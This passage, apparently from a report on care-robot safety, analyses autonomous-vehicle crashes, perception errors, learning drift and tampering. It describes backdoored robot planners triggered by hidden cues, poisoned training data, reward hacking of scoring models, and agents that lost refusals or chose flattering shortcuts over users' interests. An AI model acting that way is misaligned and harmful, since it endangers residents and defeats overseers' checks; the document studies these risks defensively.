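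Both probabilities mean that the shape is almost certainly not a person, and testers would need hundreds of similar shapes to find out whether one in twenty or one in a hundred was really a person. A system that passes only the most likely label to the planner does worse. If perception rates the shape as 70% bedding and 30% resident, the planner receives "bedding" and treats the chance of a person as zero, even though 30% is fifteen times the threshold.

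A low threshold also causes false alarms. Among shapes with a p of 0.02, the robot would stop for 49 heaps of bedding for every person. Anyone who works around such a robot will want it to stop less often, and a similar worry about false alarms contributed to a fatal crash in 2018.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recorded data to reconstruct how its software had classified her.

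| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
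| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time and tracked her until the crash. The problem was how the software used its labels. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from how that kind of object usually moves, such as a vehicle following its lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only while it labeled the object a pedestrian, and that label appears nowhere in the record.

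The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits. It didn't brake, because its software predicted that a vehicle would continue along the next lane.

When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. It relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had also designed the software not to brake at full force if that would lessen the impact but not prevent it. The crash therefore resulted both from labels that kept the software from detecting the danger for more than four seconds and from a deliberate design choice to prioritise avoiding unnecessary braking over responding quickly.

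Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when it can't avoid a collision. The company claimed to investigators that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, made the opposite choice about unknown objects. After a collision, its software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable person, whether or not it had labelled the object. Nevertheless, on 2 October 2023, one of its cars dragged a woman about six metres along a street in San Francisco.

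A human-driven Nissan hit the woman first and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with the woman underneath. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, published a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent that explains why the robotaxi moved again.

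The software worked out where the car had been hit from its tracking of nearby objects just before the impact. At that moment the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This set off a manoeuvre to get the car out of traffic instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map made the software search for another place to stop. The car stopped only after resistance from her body made the wheels turn unevenly. One of its side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

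Exponent found that the software's patchy recognition of the woman as a pedestrian didn't contribute to the dragging, because the software responded to unlabelled objects in the same way. In the decision rule, the mistake was mainly in h. The software chose a manoeuvre that is usually safe after a side impact but was extremely dangerous with somebody under the car. A care robot could make the same mistake if it recognised a resident but missed that her sleeve was caught in its arm, and backed away to give her room.

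Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical of the design. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he writes that the car had tracked a pedestrian up to a collision a few feet away and then behaved as if she had ceased to exist. He argues that it should have needed a remote operator's approval before moving again. He and Exponent also differ in emphasis on the first impact. Exponent wrote in its summary that the car might not have been able to avoid it, while Koopman cites a calculation from the same analysis that braking immediately when she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented contact.

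Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. By the time NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, Cruise had stopped operating and none of its driving software was running on public roads.

### How categories shift in ordinary use

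Neither crash involved an attacker, and a care robot's perception can also change for ordinary reasons, such as dimmer light. *OA-NBV* (2026) describes a system that relies on a person detector to help a mobile robot find a good view of a person in clutter. The paper reports that the detector occasionally failed in darker outdoor conditions, which stopped the whole system from running.

Posture and lighting also affect whether a robot recognizes a person. *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) describes a camera-equipped cane for blind people that detected 91% of the people it encountered indoors. The researchers attribute this partly to the clear outline of a standing person in controlled light. Both are missing when a resident is on the floor at night, and a blanket or loose dressing gown hides more of the outline.

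Robots also have to recognise people who use mobility aids. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) trained seven object detectors on video of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. They measured each detector's average precision, which rises when it finds more people and falls when it makes false detections. The best detector reached 72.2% for people alone in wheelchairs and 44.1% for pedestrians without an aid, but no detector exceeded 14.0% for cane users. The wheelchair result suggests that suitable training data can largely solve the problem for a group that ordinary datasets neglect.

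The detectors often mistook cane users for pedestrians without an aid. A robot that makes this mistake has still found a person, so p is right, but if it then assumes that the person is steady on their feet, it will underestimate how badly a light bump could hurt them. When something partly hid a person, average precision fell steeply, from 56.0% to 13.4% for one of the best detectors, while a measure of how many people it found stayed roughly level. The second result is fairly reassuring, since missing a person is the more dangerous error. However, the conditions were far from those of a care home. The video showed graduate students acting out the use of mobility aids in a car park, filmed from a four-metre pole.

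Falls are even harder to detect. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), a review of the field, reports that camera systems for detecting falls increasingly rely on estimates of the body's pose, and that recordings of real falls are scarce. In tests on wheelchair users, *SAFER-Activities* (2026) found that pose-estimation models had the most trouble locating the knees, ankles and head, probably because something blocked the camera's view. A system that misplaces these points may be less able to tell whether someone is sitting in the chair or has slid out of it.

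A robot may also see the resident clearly but miss the danger. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on exploring simulated homes and reporting hazards such as objects on the floor, appliances in a sink or flammable things beside a stove. The best existing model scored about 34.7% on F1, which combines the share of reports that were correct with the share of hazards found. A human inspector scored 98.0% on a sample of the same tasks. The models mainly failed by overlooking hazards, not by reporting false ones. In the decision rule, an overlooked hazard has an h of zero. Some of the gap may come from poor exploration rather than poor judgement, because a model can't report a hazard it never looked at.

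Yao and colleagues also trained a small model on examples of hazard inspection, which raised its score in homes it had not seen from 18.7% to 45.3%. Training data can evidently change hazard recognition a lot, and there is no reason to expect every later round of training to improve it.

Retraining can shift p even when every new label is correct. Suppose 5% of the floor shapes in the original training data were people. The robot then spends a year among dropped towels and bedding, and the makers retrain it on data in which only 1% of floor shapes are people. If the network learns these proportions accurately, probability theory gives

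new odds of a person = old odds × (1/99) / (1/19) ≈ old odds × 0.19

An image that fits a person and a heap of bedding equally well used to give a p of 0.05. It now gives 0.01, which is below the threshold of 0.02, so the robot no longer stops for it. An image that used to give a p of 0.5 now gives about 0.16, which is still far above the threshold, so the robot still stops. A test that used only fairly clear images would therefore show no change in behaviour.

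The new estimate of 0.01 for an ambiguous image is correct if one in a hundred shapes on the floor in that home really is a person. It is too low if the data undercount people, for example because the home deletes footage of falls to protect residents' privacy, or because nurses usually reach a fallen resident before the robot does.

An attacker can also cause such a shift on purpose. In *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) added a vision module with a backdoor to the software of a physical robot arm. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. The arm worked normally until a certain everyday object came into view, and then it acted on the wrong object, although its instruction had not changed. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues treat hidden triggers in perception as an established class of attack. They also warn that many robots and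 other AI systems use the same kinds of image-processing networks, so weaknesses in those networks spread to everything built on them.

### Telling a changed category from a changed goal

As with the dark shape on the way to the kitchenette, an observer can't tell from the robot's movements alone whether p or λ has fallen. In the stopping example, a drop in λ from 1 to 0.2 has the same effect as the drop in p from 0.05 to 0.01.

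A realistic dummy in full light helps only if stopping also carries a large penalty, for instance because the alternative to the direct route is a very long detour. While the penalty for stopping is 1, even a robot with the lowered λ stops for the dummy.

| Scene | Misreads dim shapes (λ = 1) | Gives harm less weight (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Dim light, stopping costs 1 | Harm 0.5: carries on | Harm 0.5: carries on |
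| Clearly visible dummy, stopping costs 1 | Harm 50: stops | Harm 10: stops |
| Clearly visible dummy, stopping costs 20 | Harm 50: stops | Harm 10: carries on |

Only the last scene distinguishes them. Nobody knows these numbers in advance for a real robot, so testers would have to lengthen the detour step by step, find the length at which the robot stops taking it, and compare that with the same measurement from an earlier version.

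The test fails if the robot misjudges people even in good light. For example, a robot that mistakes wheelchair users for furniture would carry on in the last scene if the dummy sat in a wheelchair, so its goal would seem to have changed. Repeating the scene with a standing dummy would show that the problem is limited to one group. But it wouldn't show whether the robot fails to recognise wheelchair users as people or learned in training the proxy goal of protecting people who stand.

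Testers can try to tell a misjudgment from a changed goal by adding evidence about what the object is and changing nothing else. They might play a recorded voice from the wheelchair, or tell the planner that somebody is sitting in it. If the robot then stops, it probably lacked the information and its goal is intact. If it carries on, the result is less clear, because many VLAs make little use of language input.

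In Tempe, the software had recorded a label for the woman at every step, so investigators didn't need such experiments to find out how it had classified her. A VLA that turns images directly into movements may leave no such record.

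## How learning on the job can wear down protective behaviour

A robot can start work with the right goal and reliable perception and still become less careful around people through its own authorised learning, even if nobody attacks it or gives it a bad instruction. The change happens gradually over many updates, each of which makes the robot a little better at its tasks.

Drift mainly lowers λ, the weight on harm in the simplified decision rule. In the earlier example, stopping has a penalty of 1 and an injury has a penalty of 50, so the robot stops for any shape whose probability p of being a person is above 0.02. If λ falls from 1 to 0.1, that threshold rises to 0.2. The robot would then no longer stop for a resident who has fallen half behind the bed if it puts p at 0.1. It would still stop for a person in plain view, where p is 1, because λ × p × 50 = 5, which is more than the penalty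 for stopping. Staff who watch it in a lit corridor would therefore notice no change.

### Why each update favours acting

When the robot stops for a dark shape, its log records only a delay, whether the shape was bedding or the resident, because a prevented injury leaves no entry. A success signal that measures only whether the robot finished its task, like the one in Wang and colleagues' sixteen-robot fleet, doesn't reward the stop in either case. Some stops last long enough to make the attempt fail, so over many nights stopping scores slightly worse than walking on.

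Under that fleet's update rule, a small difference in estimated success can add up over repeated updates. Suppose the robot walks past an ambiguous shape 1% of the time, T is 0.1, and the estimated chance of success is 0.98 for walking on and 0.95 for stopping. One update multiplies the odds of walking on by exp(0.03 / 0.1), or about 1.35. If each update starts from the previous update's policy, the robot walks on 17% of the time after ten updates and 80% after twenty.

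Wang and colleagues' rule always starts from the demonstration-trained policy, so in their system the odds would rise by a factor of 1.35 and stay there, as long as the estimates didn't change. Tying a policy to a fixed reference limits both how far it can drift and how much it can improve. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on a video-trained model in which researchers removed such a tie. Training collapsed after some initial progress, and the researchers blamed the loss of previously learned behaviour.

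Counting injuries as failures would make the updates favour stopping. If one in twenty of the shapes is a person, and the robot injures everyone it walks into, the true success rate for walking on is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93, which is lower than the 0.95 for stopping. But the robot can learn this only from occasions when it walked on. If it has walked on twenty times, there is a 36% chance that every shape was bedding, in which case the training data contain no injuries.

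### Harmless experience in a simulated household

The closest experimental evidence for a bias towards acting comes from language-model agents, which resemble a care robot's planner. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seven language models with fixed weights planned tasks in a simulated household. Each agent gathered experience from 269 harmless tasks and stored it in memory as short lessons or workflows. It then received 269 different instructions that were hazardous to carry out. At each step, it retrieved the three most relevant items from its memory.

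In one version, the researchers filled the memory beforehand and then froze it. In the other, the agent added to its memory as it worked. The table shows the share of hazardous instructions that the agents carried out, according to an automatic judge. It covers the five models that the researchers also put through a control test.

| Model | No experience | Frozen memory | Growing memory | Control: longer instructions, no experience |
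|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 29.0% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 39.0% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 28.6% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

For GPT-4o, the rise with a frozen memory was 21 more hazardous tasks out of 269. For the other two models, both from the Qwen3 family, it was about eight or nine percentage points.

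To test whether a longer prompt alone makes a language model less reliable, Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which they removed the stored experience and padded the standing instructions to the same length. The rates stayed within about three points of their starting values, so the content of the memories explains most of the increase. The evidence is weak for Qwen3-235B, whose rate rose 2.6 points with a growing memory but changed at least as much in the control.

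None of the stored lessons was dangerous in itself. One advised the agent to find and activate key components, such as lighting. In the paper's example, a memory-equipped agent told to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet cited that lesson as a reason to light the candle before shutting it away.

Three annotators examined the household cases in which an agent had been safe without memories and unsafe with them. They attributed most cases to advice that was risky in that setting or to general routines for getting things done. In 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent produce a properly formatted plan. Those agents had seemed safe earlier partly because they were incompetent, so some of the measured decline in safety reflects a gain in skill. The standing instructions printed in the paper also call for a list of steps and encourage the agent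 to try even when items are missing. They contain nothing about refusing, which probably makes it easier for a few memories that favour action to lead the agent into unsafe behaviour.

As memory grew, the rates rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting rate. Retrieving seven or nine memories at a time was worse than retrieving one or three. Zhao and colleagues also ran one agent on harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps, and its rate of unsafe behaviour on a separate test rose from about 52% to 55%. Such a small rise over such a long run suggests that most of the harm from this kind of drift may occur early.

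The researchers then added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the memory. Records of carrying out these tasks made the agents less safe. Records of refusing them kept the unsafe rate down, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too often. A mix of both gave results in between. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that retraining a language model's weights on too many safety examples similarly makes it reject harmless requests. In a care home, excessive refusal can also lead to injuries, because a resident may try to get out of bed alone if the robot won't help.

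### Self-training and lost refusals

Drift also appears when agents change their own weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. The researchers examined models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model scored worse on safety tests after the training. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually, and no single update accounted for the decline.

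Another agent, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks chosen based on its recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided. The training rewarded competence with computers, and nobody had trained the agent to be less cautious.

The largest drop came from memory alone. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies over three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while its success rate at writing that code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent therefore often failed to produce harmful code even when it didn't refuse. A robot's maker couldn't rely on failed attempts being harmless, because a clumsy attempt to lift someone can still hurt them.

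### Tracing the failure to the learning

Testing an agent before and after it learns can't show that the learning caused a particular failure, because language-model agents vary from run to run. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each learning agent with a twin that never updates itself. The agents are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. During five ordinary tasks, the learning agent may revise one part of itself (its operating rules, memory or reusable tools). The researchers then stop its updates and give both agents five safety tests. They count a failure only if the twin stays safe and a language-model judge rates the link between the failure and an earlier update at least 4 out of 5.

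Across three models, the learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the twins failed none. They also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%. In one case, an agent had built a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. In other cases, a rule that began with "always" took priority over an earlier safety instruction.

The contrast between 316 and zero exaggerates the effect, because an automated search rewrote the tests until it found ones that the twin passed and the learning agent failed. Across all the versions tried in the search, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%). Even this gap may be wider than it would be in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find a difference.

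Das and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can trace a failure only to the learning process as a whole. To trace it to one stored rule or tool, they would need to compare two copies of the system that differed only in that item. A robot maker could use the same method by keeping a copy of the robot as delivered and comparing the two. But two physical runs never begin in exactly the same conditions, so the maker would need repeated trials to separate the effect of learning from chance.

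### Exploited success signals

The success signal in the cases above was incomplete. A robot can also learn to exploit a signal that rewards the wrong thing. In both robot fleets described earlier, human operators marked the attempts, which is slow and expensive. Some researchers instead use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to score videos of the robot.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot policy trained only on such scores. Its predicted reward rose during training, but it never completed the task. On a nut-fitting task, the scoring model had awarded success before the robot finished, and the policy learned to collect those premature rewards. By the test described earlier, the signal is at fault, because the robot's behaviour scores well on it.

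*SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robots that learn from video-based scores, found the same weakness in general-purpose models. When models such as GPT-5 and Gemini did the scoring, most failures came from policies that raised their scores without solving the task. A model built for scoring made this mistake less often, and its failures came more from scores that were too flat or noisy to learn from. All the scoring models sometimes missed brief events, misread objects that were partly out of view, and gave credit when the robot was only close to finishing. In a care home, they could therefore miss a knock to a resident's elbow, which is brief and often happens partly out of view.

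Even a perfect judgement of the final result can miss unsafe behaviour along the way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey mainly about language and multimodal models, points out that an evaluator can't tell a sound route to the right answer from a flawed one if it discards the intermediate steps. Likewise, a robot that pushes past the resident can earn the same score as one that waits.

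Protective behaviour can wear down even when a model's weights are fixed. Shao and colleagues gave language models records of past actions and customer feedback in 40 invented cases. In one, a medical assistant whose records showed good ratings for reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models chose the action with the best past ratings over the user's or the organisation's real interests in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote these histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the figure measures how readily models take a shortcut when there is one. Real records may contain such shortcuts less often.

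### Errors in learning from people

Corrections from people around the robot may help, since a resident can object to something the success signal leaves out, but the robot has to work out what each correction was about. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that learns from physical pushes. In their example, a woman pushes the arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot measures its distance from the table but not from people. Her push happens to lower the arm, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

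The standard learning rule makes this error automatically. The robot gives each feature of a path a weight and chooses the path with the lowest weighted total. After a push, it updates each weight as follows:

new weight = old weight − α × (feature total on the pushed path − feature total on the original path)

Suppose the only feature is height above the table, its weight is 0, and the learning rate α is 0.1. If the push reduces the total height by 2, the new weight is 0.2. The robot now penalises height, so its arm travels lower from then on, whether or not that is what the woman wanted.

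Bobu and colleagues' solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way to get the change that the robot noticed. They estimate

β = k / (2 × (effort of the actual push − least effort for the same change))

where k is the number of joints the push can act on and effort is the squared size of the push. For an arm with seven joints, suppose that the least effort needed to lower it that far is 1. A push straight down with an effort of 1.5 gives a β of 7, so the person probably did want the arm lower. A mostly sideways push with an effort of 10 gives about 0.4. The person probably meant something else, and the robot learns little from it.

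The researchers recorded twelve people correcting a robot arm that carried a cup. β was significantly higher when the robot had a measure for whatever the person was correcting. When it had no such measure, β was near zero, but the pushes still shifted the features noticeably, so a robot without this check would have learned from them. In a separate study with people and a working robot, the check reduced unintended learning. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), acknowledges that the check doesn't teach the robot the behaviour the person wanted. A resident who pushes the robot away may therefore have to do so again the next day.

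A VLA has no short list of features like this, and its internal representation may well include distance from people. Bobu and colleagues argue that the problem is general, because any model will miss some of the reasons behind what people do. When a fleet learns from operators' corrections, the data contain the corrected movement but not necessarily the reason for it.

A robot can also learn a preference that works in one situation but fails in others. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The person wants the robot to keep liquids away from anything that water can damage, but the robot may learn only to avoid laptops. It would then carry a glass of water over a resident's hearing aids. This is the same problem as a proxy goal learned in training, but it arises after delivery, from a few demonstrations.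 The person giving them doesn't know which situations would show the difference between what they meant and what the robot learned.

The method uses a language model to infer the intention behind the demonstrations, then matches new objects to familiar ones based on that intention. In simulated tests with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, it was better than the next-best method at predicting which of two movements a person would prefer, by about 7% on two simpler tasks and 20% on two harder ones. It also worked on a physical robot arm. But it relied on written descriptions of the objects, and it doesn't yet request help when the intention is uncertain. An inference that is too narrow or too broad could therefore shape the robot's behaviour without anyone noticing.

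### Forgetting in robot policies

Robot policies can quickly lose old behaviour when developers train them on new tasks. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a vision-language-action (VLA) model reached 93% success on new simulated tasks after ordinary retraining, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and to zero on six of them. The tasks tested skills such as moving objects, not safety rules, but ordinary retraining does nothing specific to preserve safe behaviour. A robot that spends months fetching and carrying in empty rooms gets no practice in waiting for a frail person to pass, so it could lose that behaviour too.

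Developers can reduce forgetting by updating only a small set of added weights, or by mixing older examples into the new data. The older examples help preserve protective behaviour only if they include situations that call for it. Retesting the robot on old tasks may not reveal a loss of protective behaviour, because a robot can complete a task and still act unsafely. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, compared two VLAs with almost identical success rates, 32.0% and 31.8%, and found that their rates of safety violations differed by six percentage points.

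The same benchmark shows why a rising number of accidents isn't always drift. VLAs that hadn't been trained for its tasks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time but counted as safe in roughly 78% to 83% of runs. In half to four-fifths of those safe runs, the arm never engaged with the objects. A robot that becomes more capable will have more opportunities to do harm, even if it weighs harm as it did before. Similarly, some of the household agents in Zhao and colleagues' study had more opportunities to do harm when their memories helped them write a usable plan.

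Training can also improve safety. *MANIGUARD* reports that retraining the VLAs on examples with safety annotations raised the share of runs that were both successful and safe from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes two other approaches. SafeVLA includes explicit safety constraints in the training objective, and Hi-ORS filters out harmful experience before the robot learns from it. Both of these approaches depend on someone recognising harm in the data, so they are of little use against a near miss that nobody recorded.

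Some designs divide the learning between separate networks. The failure analysis in *VLA-Stem* (2026) suggests that it is hard to combine delicate task skills with reliable safety responses in a single VLA. The system therefore keeps the VLA frozen and uses its planned path as a guide, while a separate policy adapts the movement to obstacles. In simulation, it succeeded without collisions more often than the other methods tested. If only the task policy learned on the job, a separate safety policy like this could keep its original behaviour.

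### From simulated agents to physical humanoids

The results from language-model agents apply most directly to a humanoid whose planner retrieves memories of past tasks, because such a planner uses the same kind of model and memory, and Zhao and colleagues tested household instructions. Their findings give good reason to expect that memories of finished chores can make a planner more ready to act, but not a reliable estimate of how much, since the effect varied between models and the agents wrote plans for a simulator rather than a physical robot.

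The type of danger also differs, because those agents became more willing to follow harmful instructions, while the care robot's instructions are mostly harmless, such as fetching water, and the danger comes from a person being in the way. A planner could become worse at refusing to lock a lit candle in a cupboard but remain just as good at telling the robot to wait for the resident. A VLA may not have learned to refuse instructions in the first place. The evidence about the policy is of forgotten skills and exploited scores, which make a loss of protective behaviour plausible, but that loss has not been measured directly. None of the studies tracked how closely a robot passed people before and after months of learning.

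Physical robots may also drift more slowly than software agents. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that physical trials are slow and expensive, and that people still make the final choice of which updates most systems adopt. A software agent can run through hundreds of tasks while a care robot makes one trip to the kitchenette. They add that a robot's records of what happened are partial and noisy, which makes both failures and improvements hard to verify. A fleet could make up for the slow pace by pooling its experience, but one flawed update would then reach every home at once.

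## Deliberate tampering: what can be altered and what has been shown

Someone who tampers with the robot can choose what it does and to whom, whereas drift is unintended. An attacker could alter six things in the care robot's system. They differ in the access the attacker needs, how long the change lasts and how it could reach other robots.

| Target | Access needed | What changes | How long it lasts | How it could spread |
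|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control software | Control of the robot's computer, or of the maker's updates | Anything that computer runs | Until someone installs clean software | Between robots with the same flaw, or through an update |
| Weights | The model files, at the maker, a supplier or on the robot | The planner or policy, always or only when a cue is present | Until the maker replaces the weights; retraining may not be enough | To every robot that receives the file |
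| Training data | A way to add or edit examples that the maker will use | Whatever the model learns from them | In the weights, even after someone deletes the data | To every robot whose model learned from the data |
| Stored memories | Often only something the robot will read or hear | What the planner or policy retrieves later | Until someone corrects the entry | Through memories that robots share |
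| Instructions | Speech or text that reaches the robot | The current task | Usually until the task ends | Through standing instructions that the maker sends to all robots |
| Success signal | The labels, the scoring model or the code that handles scores | What the next round of learning favours | In the weights, even after someone corrects the signal | Through shared retraining |

The evidence for these routes is uneven. Researchers have taken control of humanoids through their software and planted backdoors in robot arms. Work on tampering with memories mostly concerns software agents, and work on tampering with success signals is largely theoretical.

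### Control software

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). One attack starts from a nearby network and the other uses Bluetooth. Both give control of the computer that runs the robot's camera, speaker and motors, and Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). He also got one compromised robot to attack another automatically, but tested this on only two robots in the same room.

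In July 2026, Unitree closed a gap in its cloud service, and the attack no longer spreads the way Laflamme demonstrated. The Hacker News could not confirm which version of the robot's own software, if any, fixes the flaws. Other manufacturers' robots have weaknesses too. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) mentions a new database in which most of the listed robot weaknesses can be exploited without touching the machine.

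An attacker with this kind of control can send commands straight to the motors without changing the robot's goal. Those commands take effect regardless of what the policy has learned about the resident. If investigators then tested a copy of the policy in a laboratory, they would find nothing wrong with it.

The same access could also allow a longer-lasting change. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026) warns that an attacker with enough access could replace a robot's model weights. VicOne, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, sponsored the article, but the warning is plausible because anyone who fully controls a computer can usually overwrite its files. Neither news report on the Unitree flaws describes Laflamme replacing model weights.

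### Weights and training data

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference, provides the clearest physical demonstration of a tampered planner. The robot planned with a large language model of the kind that many robots share through a central server. Each robot adds a small set of trained numbers that adapts the shared model to its own job. The researchers put a backdoor in those numbers and left the language model unchanged. An attacker would need to supply the data for the adaptation or have access to the place where it happens, but would not need access to the robot.

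The physical robot was an arm on a wheeled base, working at a table with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. The researchers instructed it to serve an apple and added the hidden cue. It put the apple on the cutting board, picked up the knife and made the cut at the toy hand. The researchers give no success rate for the physical robot. In tests of written plans with seven language models, the tampered planners produced the harmful steps at least 97% of the time when the cue was present and planned safely at least 99% of the time when it was absent.

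Al Nahian and colleagues also had five of the tampered planners carry out ordinary household tasks in simulation. Average success was slightly higher than before the tampering for all five, so a maker who checked only the average would have seen no problem. Results on individual tasks changed much more. One model's success rate fell from 51.5% to 25.0% at turning on a light and rose from 33.3% to 66.7% at reading a book. A task-by-task comparison would have shown that something had changed, but it would not have pointed to tampering, since ordinary training could cause similar swings.

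Altered training data can also give a policy a backdoor. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), researchers added a few altered episodes to the training data of a small VLA that moved Lego bricks. The arm worked normally until a cue appeared in the instruction, then moved to one fixed position whatever the task. Such a backdoor would stop a robot from working, and in a care home it could hurt a resident who was leaning on the arm.

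A maker who inspects every recording may still miss tampering. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and Mahmud (2026) altered real recordings that were fed to a world model, a network that generates artificial training examples from them. The altered recordings looked safe to a human viewer, and the danger appeared only in the generated examples. The maker would therefore have to check those examples as well as the recordings.

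Attackers could also tamper with shared simulation files. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes objects with an altered collision shape, the hidden shape a simulator uses to calculate contact. The researchers designed the altered objects for one robot arm, but the files also damaged new policies trained for two other arms, and the effect carried over to a different simulator. One tampered file in a public library could therefore affect unconnected robot makers.

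### Instructions and memories

Giving the robot a harmful instruction requires the least access, because anyone within earshot can do it. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions to 72 language models, each controlling a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. The instructions covered nine kinds of misconduct, including delayed emergency responses, physical abuse and theft of medical supplies.

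On average, 54.4% of the models' responses broke at least one principle of medical ethics, as judged by another language model. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models. Fine-tuning on medical material did not significantly improve results overall, and adding a safety reminder to the prompt helped only modestly. The models refused plausible instructions, such as changes to a medical device, less often than openly destructive ones.

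These figures count responses, not injuries. The researchers assumed that the robot could carry out every action the model chose, and they didn't test a physical robot. The violation rate can include responses that only partly complied with an instruction, although a stricter measure ranked the models almost identically. Whether some of the instructions are dangerous depends on who gives them. A request to raise the oxygen supply on a life-support machine is dangerous from a stranger but may be correct from a doctor, and a robot that can't tell the two apart could obey the stranger or refuse the doctor.

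A robot can make a harmful movement without a harmful plan. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 in which a large language model writes the replies and a smaller model turns them into movements. When the large model answered a request for computer code, its reply called for no physical action, but the smaller model turned it into a punch. Checking only the large model's reply would have revealed nothing harmful.

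Nakao and Takemoto tested each instruction in a fresh session, so none affected the next. In a robot with lasting memory, an earlier instruction can affect later behavior. *MemSecBench* (2026) gives an example of an office software agent that stores a temporary instruction without its time limit and later follows it as a standing rule. In the care home, a visitor might tell the robot to keep the bathroom door locked tonight because the floor is wet. If the robot stored only "keep the bathroom door locked", it could keep the resident out for weeks.

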